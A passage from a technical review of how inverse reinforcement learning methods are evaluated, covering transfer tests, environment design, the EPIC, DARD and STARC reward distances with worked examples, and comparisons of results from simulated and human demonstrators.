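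GAIL's score barely fell under Jitter but dropped by more than two thirds under Layout. In one task, the agent drove through much the same arc wherever it started. New colours were often a bigger problem than new shapes, and some agents froze when a block had an unfamiliar colour. A camera that follows the robot helped with new positions because the policy could turn until the goal was straight ahead and then drive forwards. Learning from all tasks together mostly didn't help, perhaps because the policy used colour to tell the tasks apart.

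A single transfer score would have hidden these differences. But the main experiments transferred policies directly and did not retrain on a frozen reward, so they show how much each change harms the performance of memorised behaviour but do not show whether an inferred reward would do better. Toyer and colleagues also tried apprenticeship learning, an older form of IRL, but could not get it to work well on most tasks.

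### Choosing where the demonstrator acts

The tester can also vary the environment during the demonstrations. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) describes a maze with three goal squares in which the demonstrator always walks to the nearest one. Repeating the task in that maze never reveals the other two. Moving the walls changes which goal is nearest, and a few well-chosen mazes reveal all three.

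Their method maintains a posterior over rewards and picks the next environment T by solving

max_T min_π E_R[G*_{R,T} − G_{R,T}(π)].

Here G_{R,T}(π) is the return of policy π under candidate reward R in environment T, and G* is the highest possible return. For each environment, the method finds the policy with the lowest average regret over the candidate rewards. It then picks the environment where even that policy has high regret.

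For example, an agent can go to A, B or C. Earlier demonstrations have shown that A is worth 3, but B and C could be worth 2 and 1 or the reverse, with equal probability. With A open, going there has zero regret under both candidate rewards, so another demonstration wouldn't help the learner choose between them. With A blocked, going to B has a regret of 0 under one candidate and 1 under the other, or 0.5 on average, and the same is true of C. The method therefore blocks A, and an optimal demonstrator's next choice shows which candidate is correct. Blocking everything would again give zero regret, so the method also avoids environments where no reward can be reached.

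Kleine Buening and colleagues built one version of their method on Bayesian IRL for small environments and another on AIRL for larger ones. They report that choosing environments made the learned rewards more robust and reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

### How many environments are enough

Two environments can be enough to identify the reward. In the three-state example, the demonstrator takes a in the original world, which fits both rewards, and b in the swapped world, which rules out the alternative. An error that shaping hides in one environment stays hidden only if it is also equivalent to shaping in the second, and few errors are. According to earlier results cited in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can determine the reward up to a constant under the Boltzmann-like models that this theory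 uses. Those results assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's exact policy. A second environment also wouldn't help the learner infer the reward in a room that a wall closes off in both.

The 2026 paper adds a bound for finite data. The bound assumes a table of states, a reward that is linear in known features, and a demonstrator whose randomness is given to the learner. Under these assumptions, the regret in a new environment is at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second depends on the parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but that none of the training environments reveal, so more demonstrations in those environments do not reduce it.

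Each method received 100 demonstrations from random MDPs with 20 states and five actions. The testers then measured its worst regret over 1,000 unseen environments. In an "even" set, the ten available training environments differed from one another by similar amounts, while in an "uneven" set, some were much alike and others were distinct. The figures are multiplied by 100, and the underlying values include a bonus for random behaviour.

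| Method | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, environments chosen by regret | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| IRL, environments chosen by information | 2.86 | 12.63 |

With demonstrations from one environment, the inferred rewards transferred worse than plain copying. Using several environments made the largest difference in the even set, where how they were chosen hardly mattered. In the uneven set, taking them in turn wasted demonstrations on near duplicates, so choosing by expected information helped far more.

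In a set of 100 random mazes, the information rule without any warm-up phase needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking the mazes in turn achieved with 100. The information rule often picked mazes with no reachable goal. The simulated demonstrator wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that the reachable squares are all worth the same. A person would probably stop instead, so this reduction in demonstrations may not carry over to human demonstrators. All these worlds were small enough to solve exactly, and the paper leaves larger ones to future work.

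### Choosing the changes

Each kind of change tests for a different fault.

| Change | Example | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Start state | Begin on the far side of the goal | Paying for a direction of travel |
| Dynamics | Swap the effects of two actions | Paying for the demonstrator's actions |
| Layout | Move a wall across the old route | Paying for places along the route |
| Body | Disable two legs | Paying for a particular gait |

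A procedure for using them:

1. Retrain in the unchanged environment first. If the reward fails there, the transfer score says nothing specific about transfer.
2. Make one change at a time and increase its size, as from Jitter to Layout. Combine changes only afterwards.
3. Run the demonstrator's old policy in the changed environment. If it still earns a high return, the change is too small to separate a reward from memorised behaviour.
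4. Train the control on the true reward in the changed environment as well, since the change may have made the task too hard for the algorithm.
5. Check that the inputs keep their meaning. Shorter legs lower a robot's torso, for example, so a reward that depends on torso height may fail even though it correctly favours running forwards.
6. Report the share of the gap between the old policy and the control that the retrained policy closed, for each change and each learned reward.

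### What a failed transfer test does not show

A learned reward can fail to transfer because the recordings lacked the necessary information. If the demonstrator always walked to the nearest of three goals and the tester then blocks that goal, no method can work out from the recordings where the other two are. DERAIL's InitShift task has the same limitation. In a small world, a tester can check for this by searching for a second reward that explains all the recordings as well as the true one but leads to a different policy in the changed environment. If one exists, the failure comes from the choice of demonstrations, and a success would depend on the method's built-in preferences among rewards.

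That search is impractical with images, so Toyer and colleagues used a human standard. They designed each task so that a person who watched a handful of demonstrations could infer the goal well enough to solve the altered versions. People use a lot of prior knowledge to do this, for instance that colour often doesn't matter when someone pushes a block into a corner. A method that lacks this knowledge can fail MAGICAL even if it infers everything that its ten demonstrations support.

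The form of the learned reward can also cause a failure. To check whether the missing torque penalty explains AIRL's result on the disabled Ant, a tester could remove the penalty from the true reward, train a policy on what remains and score it under the full reward. If that policy also earned about 40% of the control's return, even a perfect state-only method would probably do no better.

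## Measuring the distance between inferred and true reward

A transfer test evaluates an inferred reward in one changed environment at a time, and each trial requires training a new policy. In a hidden-reward test, the tester has both rewards as programs and can compare their values on the same transitions, which takes less computation. But shaping and rescaling can change every value of a reward without changing the behaviour it leads to, so a useful distance should not be affected by either.

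Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which they believe is the first such distance. They computed a low-precision estimate for a set of hand-written rewards on PointMass in 17 seconds, compared with hours for retraining.

### EPIC in two steps

The first step, canonicalisation, rewrites each reward in a standard form that is the same for all its shaped versions:

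C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S and S′ are states drawn independently from a distribution that the tester chooses, and A is an action drawn in the same way. The term E[R(s, A, S′)] is the average reward for leaving state s. A potential on s lowers every reward for leaving s by the same amount, so subtracting the average removes that potential. Adding γ times the average reward for leaving s′ removes the potential on s′ in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

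One example has two states, 0 and 1, with uniform distributions, γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for entering state 1. The shaped version adds a potential of 2 on state 1.

| Move | Reward | Canonical form | Shaped reward | Canonical form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 1 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The shaped reward averages 1.4 for transitions out of state 0, −0.6 for transitions out of state 1, and 0.4 overall. The reward for moving from state 0 to state 1 therefore becomes 2.8 + 0.9 × (−0.6) − 1.4 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.5, the same result as when starting from the original reward.

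The second step compares the two canonical rewards over a coverage distribution, a weighted set of transitions. It calculates their Pearson correlation ρ and converts it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward doesn't change the distance. The two canonical columns are identical, so ρ = 1 and D = 0. Without canonicalization, the rewards would have a correlation of 0.81 and a distance of 0.31, even though they lead to the same behaviour.

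| Correlation | 1 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |

A published distance of 0.7 means that the inferred reward is unrelated to the true one, and a higher distance means that the inferred reward tends to be high where the true reward is low.

### Errors that behaviour hides

Path and Cliff are two hand-written rewards for a 3 × 3 grid. If every move succeeds, the optimal policy for both is to walk along the middle row, so a retraining test could wrongly suggest that they are equivalent. If the agent can slip, the best policy for Cliff is to walk along the top row instead, taking a penalty of 1 to avoid risking the penalty of 4 for falling off the cliff. EPIC detects the difference without a slippery grid, giving a distance of 0.27 between the two rewards.

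The five-cell corridor from the section on small worlds shows how distance relates to regret. The true reward is 1 in cell 5, and the inferred reward adds a false reward in cell 1. The distances below use uniform coverage, and the regret is for episodes that start equally often in each cell.

| False reward in cell 1 | EPIC distance | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.47 | 4.39 |

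With a false reward of 0.5, the agent still walks to cell 5 from every cell, so the error is harmless in this corridor. It would matter if something blocked cell 5. If the coverage distribution contained only cells 4 and 5, all three distances would be 0, because the two rewards are equal there.

### What the regret bound promises

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits regret. Let R_A be the true reward and R_B the inferred one, let π_A and π_B be their optimal policies, and let G_A be the expected return under R_A. Then, with finitely many states and actions,

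G_A(π_A) − G_A(π_B) ≤ 16 K ‖R_A‖₂ D(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ).

The regret is at most the product of the distance, the overall size of the true reward, a factor for how far ahead the agent looks, and K, which measures how well the coverage distribution fits the optimal policies. K must be large enough that, at every time step, neither optimal policy makes any transition with more than K times the probability that the coverage distribution gives it. If one of these policies is certain to make a transition at some step and the coverage distribution gives that transition a probability of 1 in 1,000, K is at least 1,000. If the coverage distribution gives it a probability of zero, no K is large enough and the bound doesn't apply.

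The bound holds for any starting states and transition probabilities, so it also applies to environments the tester has never run, provided the coverage includes what the optimal policies do there. A retraining score comes with no guarantee for untested environments.

The bound is usually too loose, however, to give a useful estimate of regret. Even with K = 1, its lowest possible value, and γ = 0.9, a distance of 0.07 allows a regret of 11 times ‖R_A‖₂. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, regret cannot exceed 20 in any case. For uniform coverage, the general upper limit on K is the number of states squared times the number of actions, or about 5.2 million for a 32 × 32 Objectworld. The theorem mainly shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does.

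Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance between rewards could guarantee a minimum regret in arbitrary environments. For example, if the environment moves the agent to a random state whatever the agent does, every policy has the same expected return, so the regret is 0 for any pair of rewards, however far apart.

EPIC distances also satisfy the triangle inequality, which helps when the true reward is hard to evaluate. If a proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward and an inferred reward is within 0.10 of the proxy, the inferred reward is at most 0.15 from the true one.

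### PointMaze and the Mirage reward

Gleave and colleagues applied EPIC to the PointMaze rewards from the earlier section's comparison of retrained policies. They used three coverage distributions, from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture of the two. Distances are multiplied by 1,000, and the last column converts the first distance into a correlation.

| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixed | Correlation, random |
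|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 36 | 34 | 26 | 0.997 |
| Preferences | 69 | 100 | 57 | 0.991 |
| AIRL, state-only | 572 | 520 | 404 | 0.35 |
| AIRL, state-action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −0.20 |
| Mirage | 17 | 0.05 | 397 | 0.999 |

For the four learned rewards, the distances match the retraining results, where only the two AIRL rewards produced bad policies. The state-action AIRL reward is negatively correlated with the true reward. The rewards rank in the same order in all three coverage columns, and distances measured in the original maze predicted which rewards would fail after the wall moved.

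Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to make the measure give a misleading result. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one state on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the real goal. A random policy rarely gets that far, and an expert has no reason to go there. Mirage's measured distance from the true reward is therefore smaller than that of every learned reward under either coverage. But policies trained on Mirage reached only −30.4 in the original maze and −29.1 in the changed one, about as bad as those trained on the state-action AIRL reward.

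Mixed coverage exposes the fault, raising the distance from 17 to 397, because the expert gets past the wall and the random policy then strays from the goal. This worked because the mixture happened to reach the false reward, and it would still miss a more remote one.

Testing a reward's accuracy on recorded data has the same weakness. Suppose the corridor data include cell 1 only once in 1,000 steps. A false reward of 1.1 there adds only 0.0011 to the mean error, but an agent that starts in cell 3 and follows the inferred reward has a regret of 8.10. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that low error on the training data does not guarantee low regret. The guarantee fails because optimising a reward moves the policy away from the data, towards wherever the reward is highest.

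### DARD and impossible transitions

Broad coverage can also cause problems. EPIC's canonicalisation pairs every state with every other, so it evaluates the reward even on transitions such as a robot jumping across the room in one step. A programmed reward usually gives a sensible value for such a jump, but a neural network that was not trained on any may output almost anything.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) to avoid this. It keeps the Pearson distance but changes the canonicalisation:

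C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

S′ is now a state that the agent can reach from s in one step, and S″ is one that it can reach from s′. To sample these states, the tester needs a model of the environment, either the simulator or a model learned from data. The last term still pairs states that may not follow one another, but they are close together.

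Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances on Bouncing Balls, where an agent crosses a space full of moving obstacles, and on Reacher, a simulated robot arm. One hand-written reward was equivalent to the true one on possible moves and returned random noise on impossible ones. They learned the other rewards by regression and from preferences. The distances below use coverage from random actions and are multiplied by 1,000.

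| Task and reward | EPIC | DARD | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls, noise on impossible moves | 642 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls, regression | 690 | 28 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls, preferences | 697 | 110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, noise on impossible moves | 529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Reacher, regression | 182 | 50 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, preferences | 165 | 64 | 32.8 |

Policies trained on the true reward earned 9.6 in Bouncing Balls and 82.4 in Reacher. EPIC placed the regression reward for Bouncing Balls almost as far from the true reward as an unrelated reward, although policies trained on it performed better than that distance would suggest. In Reacher, EPIC wrongly ranked the preference reward ahead of the regression reward, while DARD ranked them correctly.

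The evidence for DARD is weaker than it looks in the table. Wulfe and colleagues designed the inputs to the Bouncing Balls networks to go wrong on impossible jumps, which helps explain why EPIC failed so badly there. In Reacher, DARD rose only from 50 to 64 while the return fell from 82 to 33, so the size of the distance gave little indication of how far the return had fallen.

DARD also works poorly when neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, because small errors in the network then dominate the comparison. This happens in robot tasks with short time steps and smooth rewards. Wulfe and colleagues found this problem in PointMaze. EPIC is probably the better choice for such tasks.

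### STARC and worst-case regret

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, criticise both distances on theoretical grounds. EPIC bounds regret relative to ‖R_A‖₂, the size of the reward entries, which can be huge even when all policies earn nearly the same return. For instance, rewards for impossible transitions increase this norm but never affect a return. Skalse and colleagues argue that regret should be measured relative to the gap between the best and worst possible returns, and they prove that EPIC provides no bound on regret measured this way.

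DARD was introduced without a regret bound, and impossible transitions still affect it. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment with three states that the agent visits in a fixed cycle whatever it does. In this environment, two rewards that are zero on every possible transition but differ on impossible ones can have a positive DARD distance.

Both distances also count some harmless differences as errors. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability. One reward gives 2 for reaching X and 0 for Y, and another gives 1 for either. The expected reward is 1 in both cases, so every policy has the same expected return under both. EPIC still assigns them a nonzero distance, which makes sense if the odds might change but not if they are fixed.

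Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) is a family of distances that removes these differences as well as shaping. The main version, Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL), starts with a fixed policy π, such as acting at random, and computes its value V^π in each state under the reward in question. The canonical reward is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV^π(S′) − V^π(s)],

where S′ follows the environment's real transition probabilities. The result is how much better action a is than what π would do on average. STARC then divides c(R) by its size, which removes scale, and measures how far apart the two results are. If the agent in the two-state example can choose which state to enter, VAL gives −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 for both rewards, as EPIC does.

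Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance d bounds worst-case regret from both sides. If the inferred reward ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, switching from π₁ to π₂ loses at most

U × (highest true return − lowest true return) × d,

and there is always some switch of this kind that loses at least L times the same product. U and L are positive constants. Unlike EPIC's bound, this one covers all policies, not only optimal ones. Any other distance with both guarantees can differ from a STARC distance only by limited factors.

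The lower bound applies to the largest loss of true reward from switching to a policy that scores at least as high under the inferred reward, but training may not make that switch. For example, if the inferred reward had a false value of 0.5 in cell 1 of the corridor, the STARC distance would be positive even though the optimal policy for the inferred reward would have no regret under the true reward.

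Skalse and colleagues tested how well the distances track regret on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random MDPs with 32 states and four actions. EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778, DARD's was 0.782 and VAL's was 0.856. Using sums of absolute values instead of squares raised VAL's correlation to 0.873. One combination of norms lowered EPIC's correlation to 0.052, so the choice of norm can matter more than the choice of canonicalisation.

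The results are less convincing outside tabular worlds. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues estimated VAL distances from samples, on a scale where identical rewards score 0 and opposite ones score 2. A shaped copy of the true reward should have scored 0 but scored 0.90. A reward with a false second target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38 and the negated true reward 1.71. The order is right, but someone who saw only the 0.90 would conclude that an equivalent reward was badly wrong. Skalse and colleagues think the scores are too high because the estimate adds up absolute values, so noise can only increase it.

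### New measures in 2025 and 2026

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that STARC needs value functions, which requires training a network for each reward in a large environment. They consider this somewhat at odds with the aim of avoiding policy training. However, evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding a good one because it doesn't require exploration.

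The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) is for cases where the tester has only a sample of recorded rewards. In an eight-state example, EPIC's canonical value for one transition should stay the same however the reward is shaped. It did when every transition was recorded, but its standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. SRRD adds further averages to the formula so that the shaping cancels over the transitions that are present. On a 20 × 20 grid where the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, EPIC did almost as badly as using no canonicalisation, and SRRD did much better.

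A hidden-reward test rarely has this problem, because the tester can evaluate both rewards on any transition. SRRD is more relevant when rewards were logged but the program that computed them is lost. Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to identify which agent a reward came from, including rewards inferred by maximum entropy IRL and AIRL. On the AIRL rewards from their gridworld, accuracy was 86.2% with SRRD, 84.9% with EPIC and 82.3% without canonicalisation. The gain is small, and this accuracy reflects how closely rewards from the same agent resemble one another rather than the true reward.

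The trajectory alignment coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), uses Kendall's tau-b to measure how closely two rankings of whole trajectories agree. Without ties, this is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. With four trajectories there are six pairs, so one reversed pair gives (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Unlike a distance between two reward functions, the coefficient can use a ranking that comes from a person.

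*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports coefficients of 0.72, 0.60 and 0.63 for its method on three simulated robots, so the method ordered between 80% and 86% of pairs correctly. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the coefficient instead of policy training, which would be resource-intensive in its environments. It argues that ranking every trajectory measures alignment better than looking only at trajectories from an optimised policy.

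But errors among the top-ranked trajectories matter most, because a policy seeks the highest inferred return. Suppose an inferred reward ranks 100 trajectories perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. Only 99 of 4,950 pairs are reversed, so the coefficient is 0.96, yet an agent maximizing the inferred reward would pick the worst trajectory. Shaping can also reorder trajectories that begin in different states, because it shifts each return by the potential of the starting state. Gleave and colleagues found the same weakness in a simple correlation of episode returns, which gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent PointMass rewards.

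### Who reports a distance, and whether it predicts returns

No one seems to have published a count of how many IRL papers report a reward distance. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, treats EPIC, DARD and STARC as established tools for evaluating rewards without training a policy, and some recent papers use EPIC.

*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) reports distances of 0.47 to 0.54 on four robot-arm tasks, lower than all three of its competitors. One competitor, at about 0.71, had learned nothing related to the true reward. The paper's method is a clear improvement on that, but its distances still correspond to correlations of only 0.42 to 0.56 with the true reward.

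*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports EPIC distance alongside policy performance and shows how the two can differ. On Reacher, the method learns a separate reward for each way of bending the arm. The true reward depends on where the fingertip is, not on how the arm bends, so each inferred reward is far from it. Taking the highest of the separate rewards at each transition lowers the distance.

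The strongest evidence against relying on EPIC alone comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which studied reward programs that language models wrote and revised. It measured the EPIC distance between each program and the benchmark's own reward on ten robot-arm tasks and four MuJoCo tasks. For most methods, the distance was about 0.2 on the arm tasks and 0.3 to 0.45 on MuJoCo, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for random rewards. But the distance did not predict which rewards produced the best policies, with rank correlations of −0.08 and +0.08.

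This is consistent with the PointMaze results, where distances from 0.04 to 0.78 separated working rewards from broken ones. The rewards here were all much closer to the true reward than chance, and the remaining differences in score may depend more on how easily a policy can learn from each reward. The coverage distribution also came only from competent policies, so it left out the early mistakes that a new policy has to learn from. EPIC therefore looks better at detecting a bad reward than at choosing among reasonable ones, though these reward programs were not inferred from demonstrations.

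*Reward Compatibility* (2025) considers a distance equal to the largest difference in return that any policy could have under the two rewards. It shows that IRL algorithms cannot guarantee finding a single reward close to the true one by this measure. Earlier papers that seem to offer such a guarantee in effect assume that someone supplies the missing information about the true reward's values. A large distance can therefore mean that the demonstrations lacked the information needed to identify the true reward, which can also cause a transfer test to fail.

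### Choosing the coverage

The regret bound requires the coverage to include what both optimal policies do, and the Mirage reward shows the cost of leaving some of it out. A sensible mixture has three parts:

- Random actions cover the states where every new policy starts learning.
- The demonstrator's trajectories cover the states that matter under the true reward.
- Trajectories from policies retrained on the inferred reward cover the places where that reward is highest, including any false peak they found.

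The third part takes no extra work if the tester is retraining anyway. All methods in a comparison should share one mixture, so the tester has to pool the retrained policies' trajectories. Recalculating the distances with each part alone is useful because a large change, like Mirage's, points to the region where the rewards disagree. In a small world, covering all possible transitions uniformly is simpler than using a mixture.

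Episode endings need separate treatment because EPIC ignores constant offsets. It gives a distance of 0 to the Hopper reward that is 5 too low everywhere, even though this offset biases the agent towards ending episodes early. Adding an absorbing state to the coverage distribution, with its reward fixed at 0 as it will be in training, lets EPIC detect the error.

Two controls test whether the estimate works. A shaped copy of the true reward should score close to 0, and several random rewards give a baseline for unrelated rewards on the same transitions. The first control would have exposed the problem with the sampled STARC distances in Reacher.

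EPIC suits tests where the dynamics may change later. STARC suits small worlds with fixed dynamics, where the tester can compute it exactly. DARD is an option for learned rewards in larger environments with fixed dynamics, if neighbouring transitions have clearly different rewards.

### When to report a distance beside a return

A distance is most useful when a paper claims to have recovered the reward, or when someone will reuse the reward in another environment. If the aim is only to imitate the demonstrator in the same environment, the policy's return is enough. If a paper reports both, disagreements between them help locate the fault.

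| Distance | Regret after retraining | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Whether the coverage includes the states that matter in later use |
| Small | Large | Policy training, using the control on the true reward; then gaps in the coverage and episode endings |
| Large | Small | A transfer test, since the error may be harmless only here |
| Large | Large | Whether the demonstrations contained enough information to do better |

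## Checking simulated results against human demonstrators

Regret, transfer scores and reward distances measure how well a method did with one demonstrator, which in most hidden-reward tests is a program. Anyone who uses such a test to choose a method for learning from people assumes that the methods would rank the same with human demonstrators. Lower scores with people would not affect this choice, as long as the same methods still scored highest.

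A rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. In this invented example, four methods learn from simulated and from human demonstrators:

| Method | Rank, simulated | Rank, human | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
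| A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The squares add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60 / 60 = 0. Three of the six pairs of methods keep their order and three swap, which is what a random ranking would give on average. A tester who chose method A from the simulated results would get the method that ranks third with human demonstrators.

Most direct comparisons of simulated and human demonstrators come from imitation learning, so they evaluate policies and don't test inferred rewards. They are still relevant to IRL because adversarial IRL trains its discriminator on the same kind of data.

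### Door and hammer

Orsini and colleagues made such a comparison in the same study of more than 500,000 agents in which they tested absorbing states. Their ten tasks use eight environments, two of which appear twice, once with demonstrations from a trained policy and once with demonstrations from a human operator. In these two, from the Adroit collection, a simulated five-fingered hand opens a door or hammers in a nail. The agents again learned from 11 demonstrations per task.

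The researchers drew the settings at random, with about 25,000 combinations per task in the main experiment. For each option, such as a reward formula, they took the 95th percentile score among all agents that used it. A user who tried 13 random combinations would have about an even chance of reaching that score.

| Choice | Machine demonstrations | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward formula | AIRL's ln D − ln(1 − D) | −ln(1 − D) |
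| Showing actions to the discriminator | Helped on most tasks | Hurt |
| Regularising the discriminator | Helped less | Helped more |
| Discriminator network | Size mattered little, unless very small | Smaller was better |

The agents' episodes on door and hammer always last 200 steps, so termination bias cannot explain why the best formula changed. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the formulas differ in how they treat behaviour that the policy cannot match. If the discriminator is as good as possible, AIRL's formula makes the policy minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

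Σ π(x) ln(π(x) / E(x)),

where π(x) and E(x) are the shares of time that the policy and the demonstrator spend in state x. The formula −ln(1 − D) minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. With only two states, the measures compare as follows:

| Mismatch | KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| Policy spends 10% of its time where the demonstrator never goes | infinite | 0.036 |
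| Policy never goes where the demonstrator spends 10% of its time | 0.105 | 0.036 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.693, which helps when some mismatch is unavoidable. Mismatch was unavoidable here because the operator could stop whenever the task seemed finished, while the policy had to continue to step 200. Some human demonstrations also ran longer than 200 steps.

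The difference in length may also explain the result for actions. If an operator took 300 steps to complete a movement, the policy has to make it 1.5 times as fast, so its actions differ from the operator's even when the hand passes through the same positions. A discriminator that is given the actions as input penalises the policy for this difference. In DERAIL, where every demonstrator is a program, AIRL did better on most tasks when its reward could depend on actions. The door and hammer results are a reason to check that finding with human demonstrators.

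People pause to think and don't always act alike in the same state, and a discriminator can learn to recognise these quirks instead of progress on the task. Regularisation restricts a network so that it doesn't memorise its training data. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can vary, was among the best regularisers on every task with machine demonstrations. PUGAIL, which allows for some of the policy's steps being as good as the demonstrator's, did better on the two tasks with human demonstrations.

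### How tuning hides the difference

The published scores are normalised by each task's own demonstrator, which obscures how much harder the human data were. Converting them back to returns under the true reward gives these approximate figures for the policies at the end of training:

| | Door, machine | Door, human | Hammer, machine | Hammer, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 2,882 | 796 | 12,794 | 3,071 |
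| 90th percentile of settings | 2,060 | 160 | 13,800 | 1,300 |
| 95th percentile | 2,620 | 650 | 16,200 | 3,600 |
| 99th percentile | 3,000 | 1,900 | 17,600 | 9,900 |
| Best of all | 3,350 | 3,120 | 18,700 | 18,300 |

With the best tuned settings, shown in the bottom row, the source of the demonstrations hardly matters. But finding those settings takes thousands of trials and requires the true return to compare them. On the door task, at the 90th percentile, policies trained on human data earned less than a tenth as much as those trained on machine data. A test that reports only the best tuned result would therefore miss most of the difficulty of learning from people.

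The best door policy also earned almost four times as much reward as the person it learned from, a normalised score of 3.73. This is poor evidence of imitation, because the programmed reward is highest when the door is fully open and the operator may have stopped slightly earlier. Orsini and colleagues suspect that some of the hammer demonstrations failed, because their returns are so low.

The human and machine demonstrations differ in skill as well as in who produced them. On the machine demonstrator's scale, the human demonstrations score 0.29 on the door and 0.26 on the hammer. Some of the changes in the best settings may therefore come from low returns, and others from pauses or the option to stop early. Adding a half-trained policy that earns about 800 on the door as a third demonstrator would help separate these causes.

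Orsini and colleagues conclude in their abstract that artificial demonstrations are not a good proxy for human data, but later acknowledge that two environments are too few for general conclusions. Their results show that the best settings can change with the demonstrator, but not how often this happens. They also scored the policies by the programmed reward, without freezing the learned rewards and retraining policies on them, so the best settings for inferring a reward could be different again.

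### Remote-controlled robot arms

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared whole methods, which makes a rank correlation possible. People steered simulated robot arms remotely, and the researchers published the recordings and code as robomimic. In the Can task, the arm must move a drinks can from one bin to another. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three seeds.

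| Method | Machine data | One experienced operator | Six operators of mixed skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 75.3 | 88.7 | 62.7 |
| BC-RNN | 68.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Behavioural cloning | 64.7 | 95.3 | 86.0 |
| IRIS | 48.0 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
| HBC | 40.7 | 100.0 | 91.3 |
| CQL | 1.3 | 38.0 | 22.0 |

BCQ and CQL are reinforcement learning algorithms that learn from recorded data and a reward for completed tasks. BC-RNN is behavioural cloning with a memory of recent steps. HBC and IRIS also account for how the task unfolds over time.

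The rankings for machine data and for the six operators have a correlation of only 0.26, which would fall to −0.30 without CQL, which came last in both. The two human columns have a correlation of 0.94. Someone who chose BCQ because of its result on machine data would get a success rate of 62.7% with the six operators' data, compared with 100% for BC-RNN.

The machine data are unusual, however, because they mix good and poor behaviour. Mandlekar and colleagues saved copies of a policy throughout its training and recorded 300 attempts from each. BCQ can use the reward to tell good attempts from poor ones, which could explain its lead. To test this with human data, the researchers had one operator record a success and a deliberate failure from each of 100 starting positions. BCQ reached only 44.7% on these recordings, while behavioural cloning reached 64.0% and IRIS 75.3%. A mixture of good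 and bad attempts is therefore not enough to give BCQ the lead, although this dataset was also smaller.

Only one other task, Lift, has machine data, because the reinforcement learning algorithm could not solve the rest. Lift is not useful for comparing rankings, since five of the six methods reached 100% on both human datasets.

On a task where two arms hand over a hammer, BC-RNN, which has memory, succeeded 71.3% of the time when trained on one operator's data, while plain cloning succeeded 17.3% of the time. Mandlekar and colleagues suggest that people act on more than what they can currently see, including what they have just done. The usual IRL models assume that the demonstrator's action depends only on the current state. A trained policy without memory satisfies that assumption by construction, so a test that uses one as the demonstrator cannot measure how much error the assumption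 causes with people.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

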